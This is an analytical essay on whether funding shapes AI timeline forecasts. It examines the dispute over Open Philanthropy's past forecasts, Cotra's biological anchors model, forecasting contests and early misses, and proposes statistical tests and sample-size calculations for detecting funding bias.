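Some of these guesses are safer than others. A developer raising money probably gains more from a short timeline, and a critic who accuses the industry of hype clearly gains from a long one. A developer facing regulation is harder to predict. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although developers facing regulation might be expected to play down the pace of progress. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed the call. A short timeline makes a slowdown easier to argue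 for, though a view on whether to slow down is not itself a timeline.

Every row lists reasons a funder might want shorter forecasts and reasons it might want longer ones, so an analyst who hadn't chosen the expected direction in advance could explain almost any result. If forecasts funded by a foundation give short timelines, she can say the foundation wanted urgency, and if they give long ones, she can say it wanted respectability.

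### The argument over a timelines "scam"

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in a 2019 post, "The AI Timelines Scam", that social and financial pressures were pushing people towards unrealistically early dates for advanced AI. She pointed to a survey in which most technology executives expected extremely advanced AI within ten years. She was also suspicious of secrecy. A group that says its reasons for expecting AI soon are too dangerous to publish may be right, but outsiders can't check those reasons.

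One critic replied that business hype was irrelevant, because most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities sell guidance, so they benefit when a new technology seems both promising and dangerous. That is a fair point, but it gives them more reason to stress how large the danger is than how soon it will arrive. A think tank can sell advice about a risk that is 30 years away, though fewer people may buy it.

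The critic's better objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure towards *long* timelines. Taylor disagreed, comparing her post to a court case, where one side's evidence can be stronger. But a court hears both sides, and she mainly presented one. The critic suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating, much as Egeland and Pelopidas asked nuclear analysts what they leave out.

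Other replies gave some reasons to expect pressure in the opposite direction. One commenter thought long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier promises failed, and feared that the field would lose its credibility after another round of exaggeration. A cautious date therefore looked more scientific. This seems to describe 2019 well, but it may fit less well now that the heads of large AI companies openly discuss very rapid progress.

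Wanting to keep an audience calm can have the same effect. In *Enough about AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that timelines create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. According to the participant, an opponent believes that convincing elites requires a very respectable and detailed case. Anticipating such reactions, a forecaster who privately expects AGI in 2029 might give officials a date of 2035 so that they keep reading.

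Neither side measured how strong these pressures were, and an incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that a claim is exaggerated. Six years after Taylor's post, one participant in the discussion wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, the boosters were right that people underrated AI in 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, describes a similar experience with forecasts from 2026.

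### Funders who need the right answer

The main reason to doubt the comparison with drug trials is that some funders base decisions on the AI forecasts they pay for. A drug company can profit from a trial that makes its drug look better than it is, but a foundation that allocates money based on its AI timelines loses if they are too short or too long.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a foundation has $600 million for safety research that will be useful only until AI can do any office job. If it expects that to happen at the end of 2032, it might spend $100 million a year. If AI instead takes until the end of 2046, the foundation will have nothing left for the last 14 years. If it plans for 2046 and spends $30 million a year, but AI gets there at the end of 2032, $420 million will be unspent. The foundation would therefore want accurate forecasts, even unwelcome ones.

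This is a strong objection to treating a safety foundation like a drug company, but it applies only to forecasts that the funder relies on. A foundation may also publish forecasts to persuade governments or donors, and an early date could help with that even if it is wrong. Developers and investors are in a similar position. A developer can lose a lot of money by building a data centre too early, so it needs an accurate internal forecast, but it can show investors a more exciting one.

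A foundation's grants are also an unreliable guide to what it believes. If AI arrives early, there will be less time to prepare and fewer people will have worked on the problem, so an extra dollar may do more good in that scenario. A foundation that sees only a 20% chance of early arrival could sensibly spend half its money preparing for it. An outsider who looked only at the grants might wrongly conclude that the foundation expects AI to arrive early.

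A foundation that needs accurate forecasts may still not get them. Its staff may have built careers on a particular view of AI, recommended grants because of it and hired people who share it. Changing their minds could mean admitting that they had misdirected years of spending. Grantees have reputations to protect too, and may guess that a forecast close to the foundation's own will be easier to fund. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, small payments for accuracy did not stop agents from leaning towards their clients. A foundation gains much more from accuracy, but only years later, perhaps after the responsible staff have left.

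The resulting bias might favour whatever the foundation already believed, whether that was a short timeline or a long one. The foundation would then be slow to change its forecast when new evidence arrived. A drug company's bias, by contrast, consistently favours its product.

### Does the field meet the conditions for selection?

The simulations described earlier require certain conditions before selection can mislead a field. AI forecasting meets most of them at least partly.

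| Condition | AI forecasting |
|---|---|
| Defensible methods give different answers | Yes. The choice of window alone can move a date by almost 18 months. |
| The funder can tell which methods suit it | Yes, because forecasters publish their dates and often their methods. |
| The funder can choose whom to pay | Usually, but forecasters may find another funder with different interests. |
| Output brings influence | Probably, since much of the debate relies on a few well-known estimates. |
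| No early, decisive check exists | Largely true of AI timelines, but less true of trend estimates. |

The second condition may be easier to meet in AI forecasting than in medicine, because a funder can read an applicant's previous timeline forecasts. Developers can also support evaluators without paying them, by letting them test unreleased models. An evaluator who loses that access may have little to say about the most capable systems.

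The last condition offers the most protection. Cardiologists waited about a decade for a decisive check, whereas the first relevant measurement of METR's trends came within two months of the January release. The fast and slow trends gave clearly different dates for when models would reach 16 hours, but models reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure just as the two trends were separating. Longer tasks would make the check more decisive, and METR has started adding them.

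Selective sharing works only if there are misleading results to share. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, these came from many small studies. AI forecasting has fewer independent datasets, but analysts can get many different answers from each one. Someone can circulate the trend since 2024 to suggest rapid progress, or the trend since 2019 to suggest slow progress, without altering either. Trying another specification also takes little work. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data, so a funder could pay for 50 analyses and publish only the three it liked.

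In Holman and Bruner's model, all the industry money favours the same drug, whereas AI funders have different interests. Those funders might therefore select rival groups of forecasters to support, widening the disagreement between them without moving the average. The average could still shift if most of the money came from one kind of funder, or if different funders wanted the same answer for different reasons. For example, a developer seeking investment and a foundation warning of danger might both welcome a short timeline.

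## What the record of AI forecasting shows so far

Most of the direct evidence on whether money has influenced AI timelines is testimony from people who gave, received or competed for grants. The fullest exchange concerns Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety research for about a decade. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after the events in dispute (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

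### Timelines that were too long

People usually suspect AI safety funders of wanting AI to seem close, but Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of the opposite in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Yudkowsky is a prominent figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He believes that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the foundation thought advanced AI was about 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He thinks both beliefs were wrong, and that the foundation let them control its grants and promoted them over better ones.

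Yudkowsky gives three pieces of evidence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a report with a median date around 2050. Joe Carlsmith later wrote a report that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky also recalls the foundation's staff telling him in person that these two reports represented its outlook, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted money.

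The third piece matters most because a grant applicant who hears it has an obvious reason to write as if the premises were true. It is also the hardest to check. Yudkowsky describes himself as an outsider to the foundation, his institute wanted its grants, and he is recalling conversations from years earlier.

He describes the staff as earnest people who failed to keep their beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In the replies he attributes the harm to selection and to anticipation, in which researchers sense what will keep them funded, but he doesn't estimate how much each contributed. He asks insiders to prove him wrong but sets a demanding standard. They must show that people with shorter timelines or greater fears controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT. Evidence that the foundation tolerated their opinions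 would not count.

### A model with room for many dates

Cotra's report matters to the dispute because its consequences could be large. In *Biological Anchors*, his essay on the report, Scott Alexander remarks that Cotra called it informal although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. He gives its forecast as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

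The report defines transformative AI as software that would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which Cotra takes to mean making the world economy grow about ten times faster. It then asks when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train such a system. What they can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. What they need falls as methods improve:

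computation needed in year t = computation needed with 2020 methods ÷ gain in efficiency since 2020.

Cotra's forecast date is the year when affordable computation exceeds the computation needed, both measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Nobody knows how much computation 2020 methods would have needed, so she estimated it using six comparisons, most of them with biology. A commenter quotes her assumptions in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

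| Comparison | FLOP needed with 2020 methods (median) | FLOP needed by 2100 | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 years |
| The human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 years |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 2 years |
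| The whole of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 2 years |

The first and last comparisons differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each gets. If affordable computation grew tenfold every three years, switching from the genome comparison to the one based on a network trained on long tasks would delay the forecast date by almost 14 years, not counting improvements in methods.

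The halving times leave more room for judgment. Cotra's main source on efficiency found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months. At that rate, requirements would fall roughly 180-fold in a decade, compared with between 7-fold and 32-fold at Cotra's rates. The slower rates are defensible, since researchers could practise directly on image recognition but can't do so on transformative AI, but they make the forecast date later.

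Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, says he went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed each parameter to the value he thought right, and got a median of about 2030. That is 20 years earlier than Cotra's own median from the same model, and earlier than 2040, the most aggressive median she considered plausible. Yudkowsky asked him why he didn't just admit that his intuition came before the parameters. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

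Neither of them mentions money here, but an analyst hoping to please a funder could have moved the date by decades in the same way.

### Did the forecast decide who got money?

Several people who knew the foundation well told Yudkowsky that its grants hadn't depended on a 30-year timeline. The commenter Buck thinks the foundation aimed most of its AI safety money at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and many also considered them likely. If the foundation had planned its AI safety work on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away, he says, that work would have looked completely different.

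He supports this with a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who later oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk until 2022. Karnofsky gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036 and wrote that this belief was important to how highly the foundation planned to prioritise AI.

Karnofsky's public forecast in November 2021 was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. In the discussion, he says he would have understood someone who put the first figure as high as 50%, and that this was plenty to justify urgent action. He also says he spent considerable time between 2016 and 2022 on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compares himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share but not the full distribution of its future price.

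These replies answer part of the charge, because they suggest that the 30-year median did not decide which projects the foundation chose. Karnofsky controlled the money and took the possibility of AI before 2036 seriously. But Yudkowsky had already said that a concession like a 10% chance of early AI would not satisfy him. He compares it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He also thinks that a funder who offers money "just in case" tends to get papers that do more harm than good.

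Commenters also raised one possible case of selection, MIRI's own grant. According to one of them, Open Philanthropy wrote in its grant report that it could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger one would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If this is right, a group that expected AI soon received less money than it might have. But its timelines may not have been the reason. Open Philanthropy could have doubted MIRI's research or disliked its manner, and we can't tell which from a single grant.

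### Grantees who tried to find out what the funder thought

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded, recalled once asking a member of the foundation's staff what they believed about some question. The staff member declined to answer because they did not want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". The researcher found this frustrating and argued that people at the centre were too opinionated to copy a funder.

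The commenter was probably Rohin Shah. The commenter mentions a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group, which fits *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded when he was a doctoral student at the centre. Shah now works at Google DeepMind, so if he was the commenter, he no longer depends on the foundation's grants.

The story shows that at least one person at Open Philanthropy recognised the danger of anticipation and tried to prevent it. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the foundation didn't know the problem was hard. It also conflicts with his memory that staff told MIRI which premises to address, though other staff may well have behaved differently.

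Refusing to answer probably had a limited effect, because the foundation published long reports by its own staff, and a grantee who wanted to know its view on timelines could read Cotra's. The researcher was confident that opinionated people wouldn't conform, while conceding that some may have. That confidence isn't strong evidence, because agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues leaned towards their clients without noticing.

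The same commenter agrees that some communities deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, but suspects that its reputation for good thinking mattered more than its money. The commenter points out that Yudkowsky's admirers defer to him even though he has no grants to give. A forecaster who copies a funder out of respect would do so without a grant, so comparing grantees with non-grantees would miss part of the foundation's influence and might make some of the rest look like an effect of money.

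Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought the reports were sincere attempts to reason in public. He accepted that the writers' jobs at a big funder were a complication, but thought it mattered more that somebody did the work at all.

### Short timelines that stayed private

Some people close to the foundation expected AI much sooner than Cotra forecast in her report, but did not say so publicly. One LessWrong commenter remembers a confidential talk in 2018 hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret. They feared that other organisations would conclude that AI was important enough to join in, but not that it was dangerous.

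The advisers kept quiet to avoid starting a race, not to please a funder, so none of the five routes fits this story well. But the effect on readers resembles publication bias. Anyone who surveyed published forecasts would have missed theirs, and the published average would have been later than the true one. Jessica Taylor complained in 2019 that secrecy protected short timelines from criticism. If the commenter's memory is accurate, it also hid how many people held them.

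Other recollections suggest this was not an isolated case. The philosopher William MacAskill recalls a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI was five years away. He says many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years, and people around the foundation generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

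In 2017, Toby Ord asked well-known colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then 17 years away, and Ord's own date was one of the three at 2034. These figures seriously weaken Yudkowsky's claim that researchers at Oxford shared a 30-year view, but they don't show who controlled the money, which he also asked about.

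Private timelines were not always shorter than public ones. Karnofsky's public median of 2060 was later than Cotra's, and he says it reflected his real views in 2021 and for several years before. Ord's exercise was also about AGI, which might arrive years before the economy grows ten times faster. The gap between private and public dates is therefore hard to measure, even for this small group.

Tom Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy argued that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative, which brings forward the expected date of transformative AI. The study came out two months after ChatGPT, when a short timeline had become easier to defend, so a cynic might suspect that the foundation had waited until it was safe to publish.

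Someone who did much of the engineering for the report replied that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and checking robustness. The CHAI researcher added that such reports normally took over a year and ended with a slow round of expert review.

This rules out excitement over ChatGPT as the reason for Davidson's conclusion. It is weaker evidence against a delay in publication, because the engineer also says that the report was practically final "well before" ChatGPT. Expert review could explain the time between completion and publication, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that anyone held the report back.

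### A funder citing its own reports

When Karnofsky summarised the evidence on AI timelines for a general audience in 2021, six of the nine detailed pieces he linked to were analyses by Open Philanthropy. He disclosed this, and also that he was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive.

That share looks like agenda-setting, since one foundation had chosen most of the questions and employed the people who answered them. But few others were writing long quantitative reports on the subject then, so an impartial author might have compiled a similar list. Only three of the nine pieces gave numerical dates for transformative AI, and these can be compared with Karnofsky's own forecast.

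| Source, as Karnofsky summarised it | By 2036 | Around 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI experts | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Open Philanthropy's "semi-informative priors" report | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

Karnofsky's forecast is close to the expert survey's. If he had ignored both of his foundation's reports and relied on the survey alone, he would have given almost the same dates after 2036 and a somewhat higher chance of early AI. His reliance on in-house work therefore seems to have changed the forecast little. It may have done more to make the forecast convincing, because a reader who sees nine sources could easily assume they come from nine independent groups.

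The two in-house reports also differ sharply. One gives a 50% chance by around the middle of the century, while the other gives only a 20% chance by the end of the century. Davidson's later report pointed to earlier dates than either. The foundation published this wide range of answers under its own name, whatever result it may have wanted.

### Paying people to disagree

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries, according to its announcement of the winners. It awarded six prizes totaling $225,000, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

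The winning essays all challenged the foundation from the same side, even though paying critics seems like the opposite of selection. An organiser acknowledged in the comments that the essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation was, and thought this unsurprising in a contest for challenges to its worldview. One reader counted five of the six essays as about risk and one as about dates. The essay about dates argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon.

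The organiser's explanation is incomplete, because entrants could also have challenged the judges by arguing that AI would arrive earlier or be more dangerous. A judge who gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 should find a good case for an 80% chance very challenging. At least one entry argued in that direction, an essay by Marius Hobbhahn on why Cotra's model should give shorter timelines, and it didn't win.

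Yudkowsky sees the prizes as a sign of which disagreements Open Philanthropy would welcome. He suggests that forecasters could work out that it was safe to contradict the foundation by being more cautious than it was. The LessWrong commenter who answered him thought the opposite was just as plausible, because a foundation worried about its image might want outsiders to hold more extreme views than its own so that it looked moderate.

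The results would be more informative if we knew what the 129 losing entries argued. If 60% of all entries were sceptical, judges picking at random would choose six sceptical winners only about 4% of the time, so the result would suggest a preference. If 90% were sceptical, it would happen about half the time. Even the first case would not prove that the judges preferred scepticism for its own sake, because they are supposed to prefer good essays and the sceptical ones may have been better.

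Open Philanthropy tried to limit what people inferred from its prizes by warning that other judges might have chosen differently and that researchers shouldn't treat the winners as a guide to its tastes. One reader still worried that people would defer to the choices because of the foundation's status. Another thought the prizes made the foundation look less concerned about AI than before, at the worst possible time. Both were reacting to what they imagined the funder believed, although the organiser said the essays had not changed the judges' views much.

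### Early misses

A few AI forecasts have resolved, and their results test some of these stories. The foundation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, but it recommended two grants to the institute two months after the tournament ended, totalling $6.3 million over three years.

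Several superforecaster predictions about AI were far too cautious. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. That is growth of about 19% a year up to 2030 and less than 6% a year after that. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Another commenter singled out the superforecasters' forecast as surprisingly bad.

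The superforecasters also doubted that AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Yudkowsky said the superforecasters had given this a 1% chance, but a reader who checked the tournament report found that they had given it at least 5%. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had said 8%, and Yudkowsky 16%. The first commenter uses Christiano's views as a stand-in for Open Philanthropy's.

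If we score the event as 1, the signed errors are about −0.95 for the superforecasters, −0.92 for Christiano and −0.84 for Yudkowsky. All three thought the event was unlikely. Yudkowsky came closest, but he gave it only twice the probability that Christiano did and about three times what the superforecasters did. We can't tell from one question who forecasts best.

These errors are evidence against the theory that forecasters tell Open Philanthropy what it believes. If superforecasters had wanted to agree with the foundation, or if it had selected them for agreement, they should have predicted faster progress. The commenter's simpler explanation is that almost everyone underestimated AI in the early 2020s. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, and said he should give more credence to the idea that superforecasters were honest but bad at forecasting AI.

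Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who has also advised Open Philanthropy, commissioned forecasts of AI performance, which the foundation paid for. These were far too low as well. He says basically everyone was surprised by how quickly AI improved on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The better forecasters adjusted after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on.

Early forecasts tended to underestimate AI progress regardless of who paid for them, so that shared error is not a funding effect. The forecasts don't show whether money made the error larger or smaller. Differences in who was recruited could also be mistaken for a funding effect. A commenter thinks the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold did better on AI because they attract people who work in AI or worry about it, and such people may also be more likely to receive grants from a safety foundation.

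### Who is ahead on the date itself?

Nobody can calculate how early or late an AI timeline was until the event happens. A commenter called titotal raised this fair objection to Yudkowsky's phrase "bad AI timelines". Ord and MacAskill both say the dates from 2017 have held up well, but they can only mean that those dates look reasonable now.

Karnofsky has moved his median from 2060 to about 2031, which suggests he now thinks 2060 was too late, though the new date could prove too early. Matthew Barnett thinks 2050 is still reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and gives 2045 as his own median. He points out that the definition requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year. An AI system could do most office work long before that happened, so the arrival of capable AI would not by itself show whether Cotra's forecast was right.

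Yudkowsky has never published an official timeline, but one LessWrong commenter tried to infer one and compare it with Cotra's. In 2017 Yudkowsky made a not entirely serious bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter takes these to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. He guesses that Cotra's equivalent date, for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone, would have been about 2056. He thinks Yudkowsky will have done better if such an AI arrives before 2037, which he considers 55% likely, and Cotra if it arrives later.

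The comparison between Yudkowsky's forecast and Cotra's is close, and the result depends on how we score it. If we count years of error, Yudkowsky's implied date will be closer if the forecast event happens before about 2042 or 2043, the midpoint between the two dates. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because his main claim was that nobody knew. When pressed to say which way Cotra's dates were wrong, he had said only that they were too late.

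The commenter also mentions forecasts that may prove much too early. Anthropic has officially predicted that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist by early 2027. That prediction can be tested soon, if people can agree on what would count as fulfilling it.

A further difficulty is that a forecaster's most likely year for AGI can come well before the median. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. A team member says that it was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, but described a plausible year that was roughly the single most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, then 12%, 10%, 8% and 7% in the following years, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031. If AGI arrived in 2030, the signed error would be minus three years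 for the most likely year and plus one year for the median.

The title may have encouraged readers to confuse the two. Yudkowsky thought it sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. Others defended it, arguing that a title without a date would have attracted less attention. Kokotajlo said his team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected in time, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. None of them says a donor wanted an early year in the title. Like the economists in Laster and colleagues' study, AI forecasters can gain publicity from a striking number whatever their funder thinks.

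### Different answers, same funder

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the work that people use to judge AI progress. It gave about 96% of the donations with stated amounts that Epoch AI lists, or $47.8 million out of $50.1 million. Almost half of that $47.8 million came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. These totals exclude what clients pay Epoch for contracts, because the list doesn't include those amounts. Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, partly to have more to spend if AI becomes very important. Its finances therefore also depend a little on AI doing well.

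Cotra's report, the semi-informative priors report and Steinhardt's forecasters did not all give the same answer. This disagreement among the foundation's grantees and staff makes it hard to believe that Open Philanthropy demanded a particular date or funded only people who agreed with it, but it does not prove that the forecasts were independent of the funder.

Forecasters can disagree widely even if funding has shifted all their forecasts by a smaller amount. Suppose four groups would have forecast 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2065 without any outside money, and a shared funder makes each of them move its date five years earlier. The published dates would be 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, which still span 30 years, and readers couldn't detect the shift from the dates alone. Disagreement also doesn't show which groups are missing, since a fifth group that expected AI in 2090 might never have found a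 funder.

A shared influence also makes it less useful to average the forecasts. If each of n forecasts has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n).

If six forecasts are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about four years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by almost eight years, which is less accurate than the average of two independent forecasts. A shared funder could cause this correlation, but so could shared data, friends or reading, and forecasters who know each other well may have all of these in common.

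The Forecasting Research Institute mainly collects other people's predictions, so its donors have less reason to care what its staff think about AI than which questions they ask and whom they invite. Two tournaments with equally honest participants could produce very different median forecasts if one recruited geopolitical forecasters and the other machine-learning engineers.

Nobody in the dispute offered a count of forecasts sorted by funder, and Steinhardt's case shows why such a count would be hard to make. The commenter who cited Steinhardt's forecasts had searched Open Philanthropy's public grants for Steinhardt's name and university, found nothing relevant and concluded that the foundation probably hadn't paid. Steinhardt corrected him. The money had probably gone directly to Hypermind, the company that ran the forecasts, so a search for the researcher who commissioned them would not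 have found it.

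## How funding bias in AI forecasts could be tested

Six kinds of study could provide better evidence than the recollections exchanged in the dispute over Open Philanthropy, though none covers all five routes of influence.

| Test | Question it answers | Data | Main confounder | Routes it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed-question comparison | Do differently funded people give different dates for the same event? | One survey, plus each person's funding | People who already expect AI soon may seek out certain employers | Selection and anticipation, mixed together |
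| 2. Signed errors | Does one group miss in the direction its funder would like? | Short-range forecasts with known outcomes | Some groups have better information | Selection and anticipation, mixed together |
| 3. Randomised sponsor | Does learning who pays change a forecast? | A new survey experiment | People may drop out when they see the sponsor | Anticipation |
| 4. Many analysts | Do differently funded teams choose methods that suit their funders? | One public trend dataset | Teams differ in training | Selection and anticipation, through methods |
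| 5. Before and after a grant | Does money change a person's forecast? | Repeated forecasts, grant dates and applicants' scores | Other news changes forecasts too | Anticipation and overt pressure |
| 6. Unpublished forecasts | Do unwelcome forecasts disappear? | Contracts, grant records and a register | Projects also fail for harmless reasons | Publication bias and overt pressure |

Before every test, researchers should write down which answer they expect each funder to welcome, since most funders could have reasons to want either a short or a long timeline.

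### Asking differently funded people the same question

The fixed-question comparison would do for AI forecasts what Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs. Researchers ask many forecasters when an event will happen, record who funds each of them, and estimate

ln(Yᵢⱼₜ) = α + β × Fundedᵢ + Qⱼ + Dₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Y is the number of years between date t, when forecaster i answers, and her median date for event j. Funded is 1 if she has the kind of funding under study and 0 otherwise. Q and D give each question and each survey date its own baseline, α sets the overall level, and ε is everything else. Because the model uses the logarithm of Y, β measures a proportional shift. If β is 0.18, the funded forecasters' dates are about 20% further away, which means 12 years instead of 10, or 48 instead of 40.

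Wording alone can move a forecast much more than that. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and randomly gave them one of two versions of each question about dates. One version asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become 50% likely. The other asked how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast reached 50% in 17 years under the first version and 34 under the second. The equation includes Q because someone who compared a developer's forecast under one wording with a foundation's under the other could mistake the effect of wording for a large effect of funding.

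It includes D because opinions can change quickly. Grace and colleagues asked about the same milestone in 2022 and 2023, and the combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047.

The biggest problem is that nobody assigns forecasters to funders at random. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people working on AGI typically expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Optimists may be more likely to enter the field, though people who work on AGI may also know more about it. If a company deliberately hires people who expect AGI soon, that is selection by a funder. But the regression would show the same gap if such people applied more often and the company hired applicants at random.

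The effects of other characteristics can be mistaken for an effect of funding. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than the rest. A funder with many grantees from Asian universities would therefore seem to favour short timelines unless the analysis adjusted for region.

Two existing projects come close to this test. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They found that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the other project, a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. The Forecasting Research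 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences on this panel between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

These results are evidence against a very large gap between AI companies' staff and everyone else. But a person's profession doesn't show who funds their work. The same category could include a policy researcher at a think tank that takes money from AI developers and another at a group that campaigns against them. A modest funding effect would also be easy to miss. If half of all forecasters gave dates 20% further away because of their funding, that would explain only about 1% of the variation in answers, given the spread assumed in the next calculation. Open Philanthropy paid for Karger and colleagues' study, and if that influenced all the participants equally, comparing them couldn't reveal it.

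A gap in the predicted direction would be evidence of a funding effect if it remained after adjusting for region, specialism and experience. A small gap would be evidence against a funding effect only if the margin of error were narrow. For example, a confidence interval from 5% shorter to 5% longer would rule out most effects large enough to matter, while one from 40% shorter to 60% longer would rule out very little, although neither result would be statistically significant.

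### How many forecasters would it take?

For two groups of equal size, the number of forecasters needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ β² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ β².

The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size if it exists. σ is the standard deviation of forecasts in log years, assumed here to be 0.8. If the typical forecast is 20 years, about two thirds of forecasters would answer between 9 and 45 years.

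This formula assumes that forecasters' answers are independent, but colleagues share offices, data and opinions. If each organisation supplies m forecasters whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number of forecasters is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten forecasters per organisation and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

| Shift to detect | β | Independent forecasters per group | Forecasters per group, ten from each organisation | Organisations per group |
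|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates 20% further away | 0.182 | about 300 | about 1,120 | about 112 |
| Dates 50% further away | 0.405 | about 60 | about 230 | about 23 |

The assumed spread seems reasonable. It implies a standard deviation of 0.67 among people in the same organisation, close to the 0.65 for the eight dates that Toby Ord collected from colleagues at Oxford in 2017. Eight people are too few to confirm it, however, and doubling σ would quadruple the required sample sizes.

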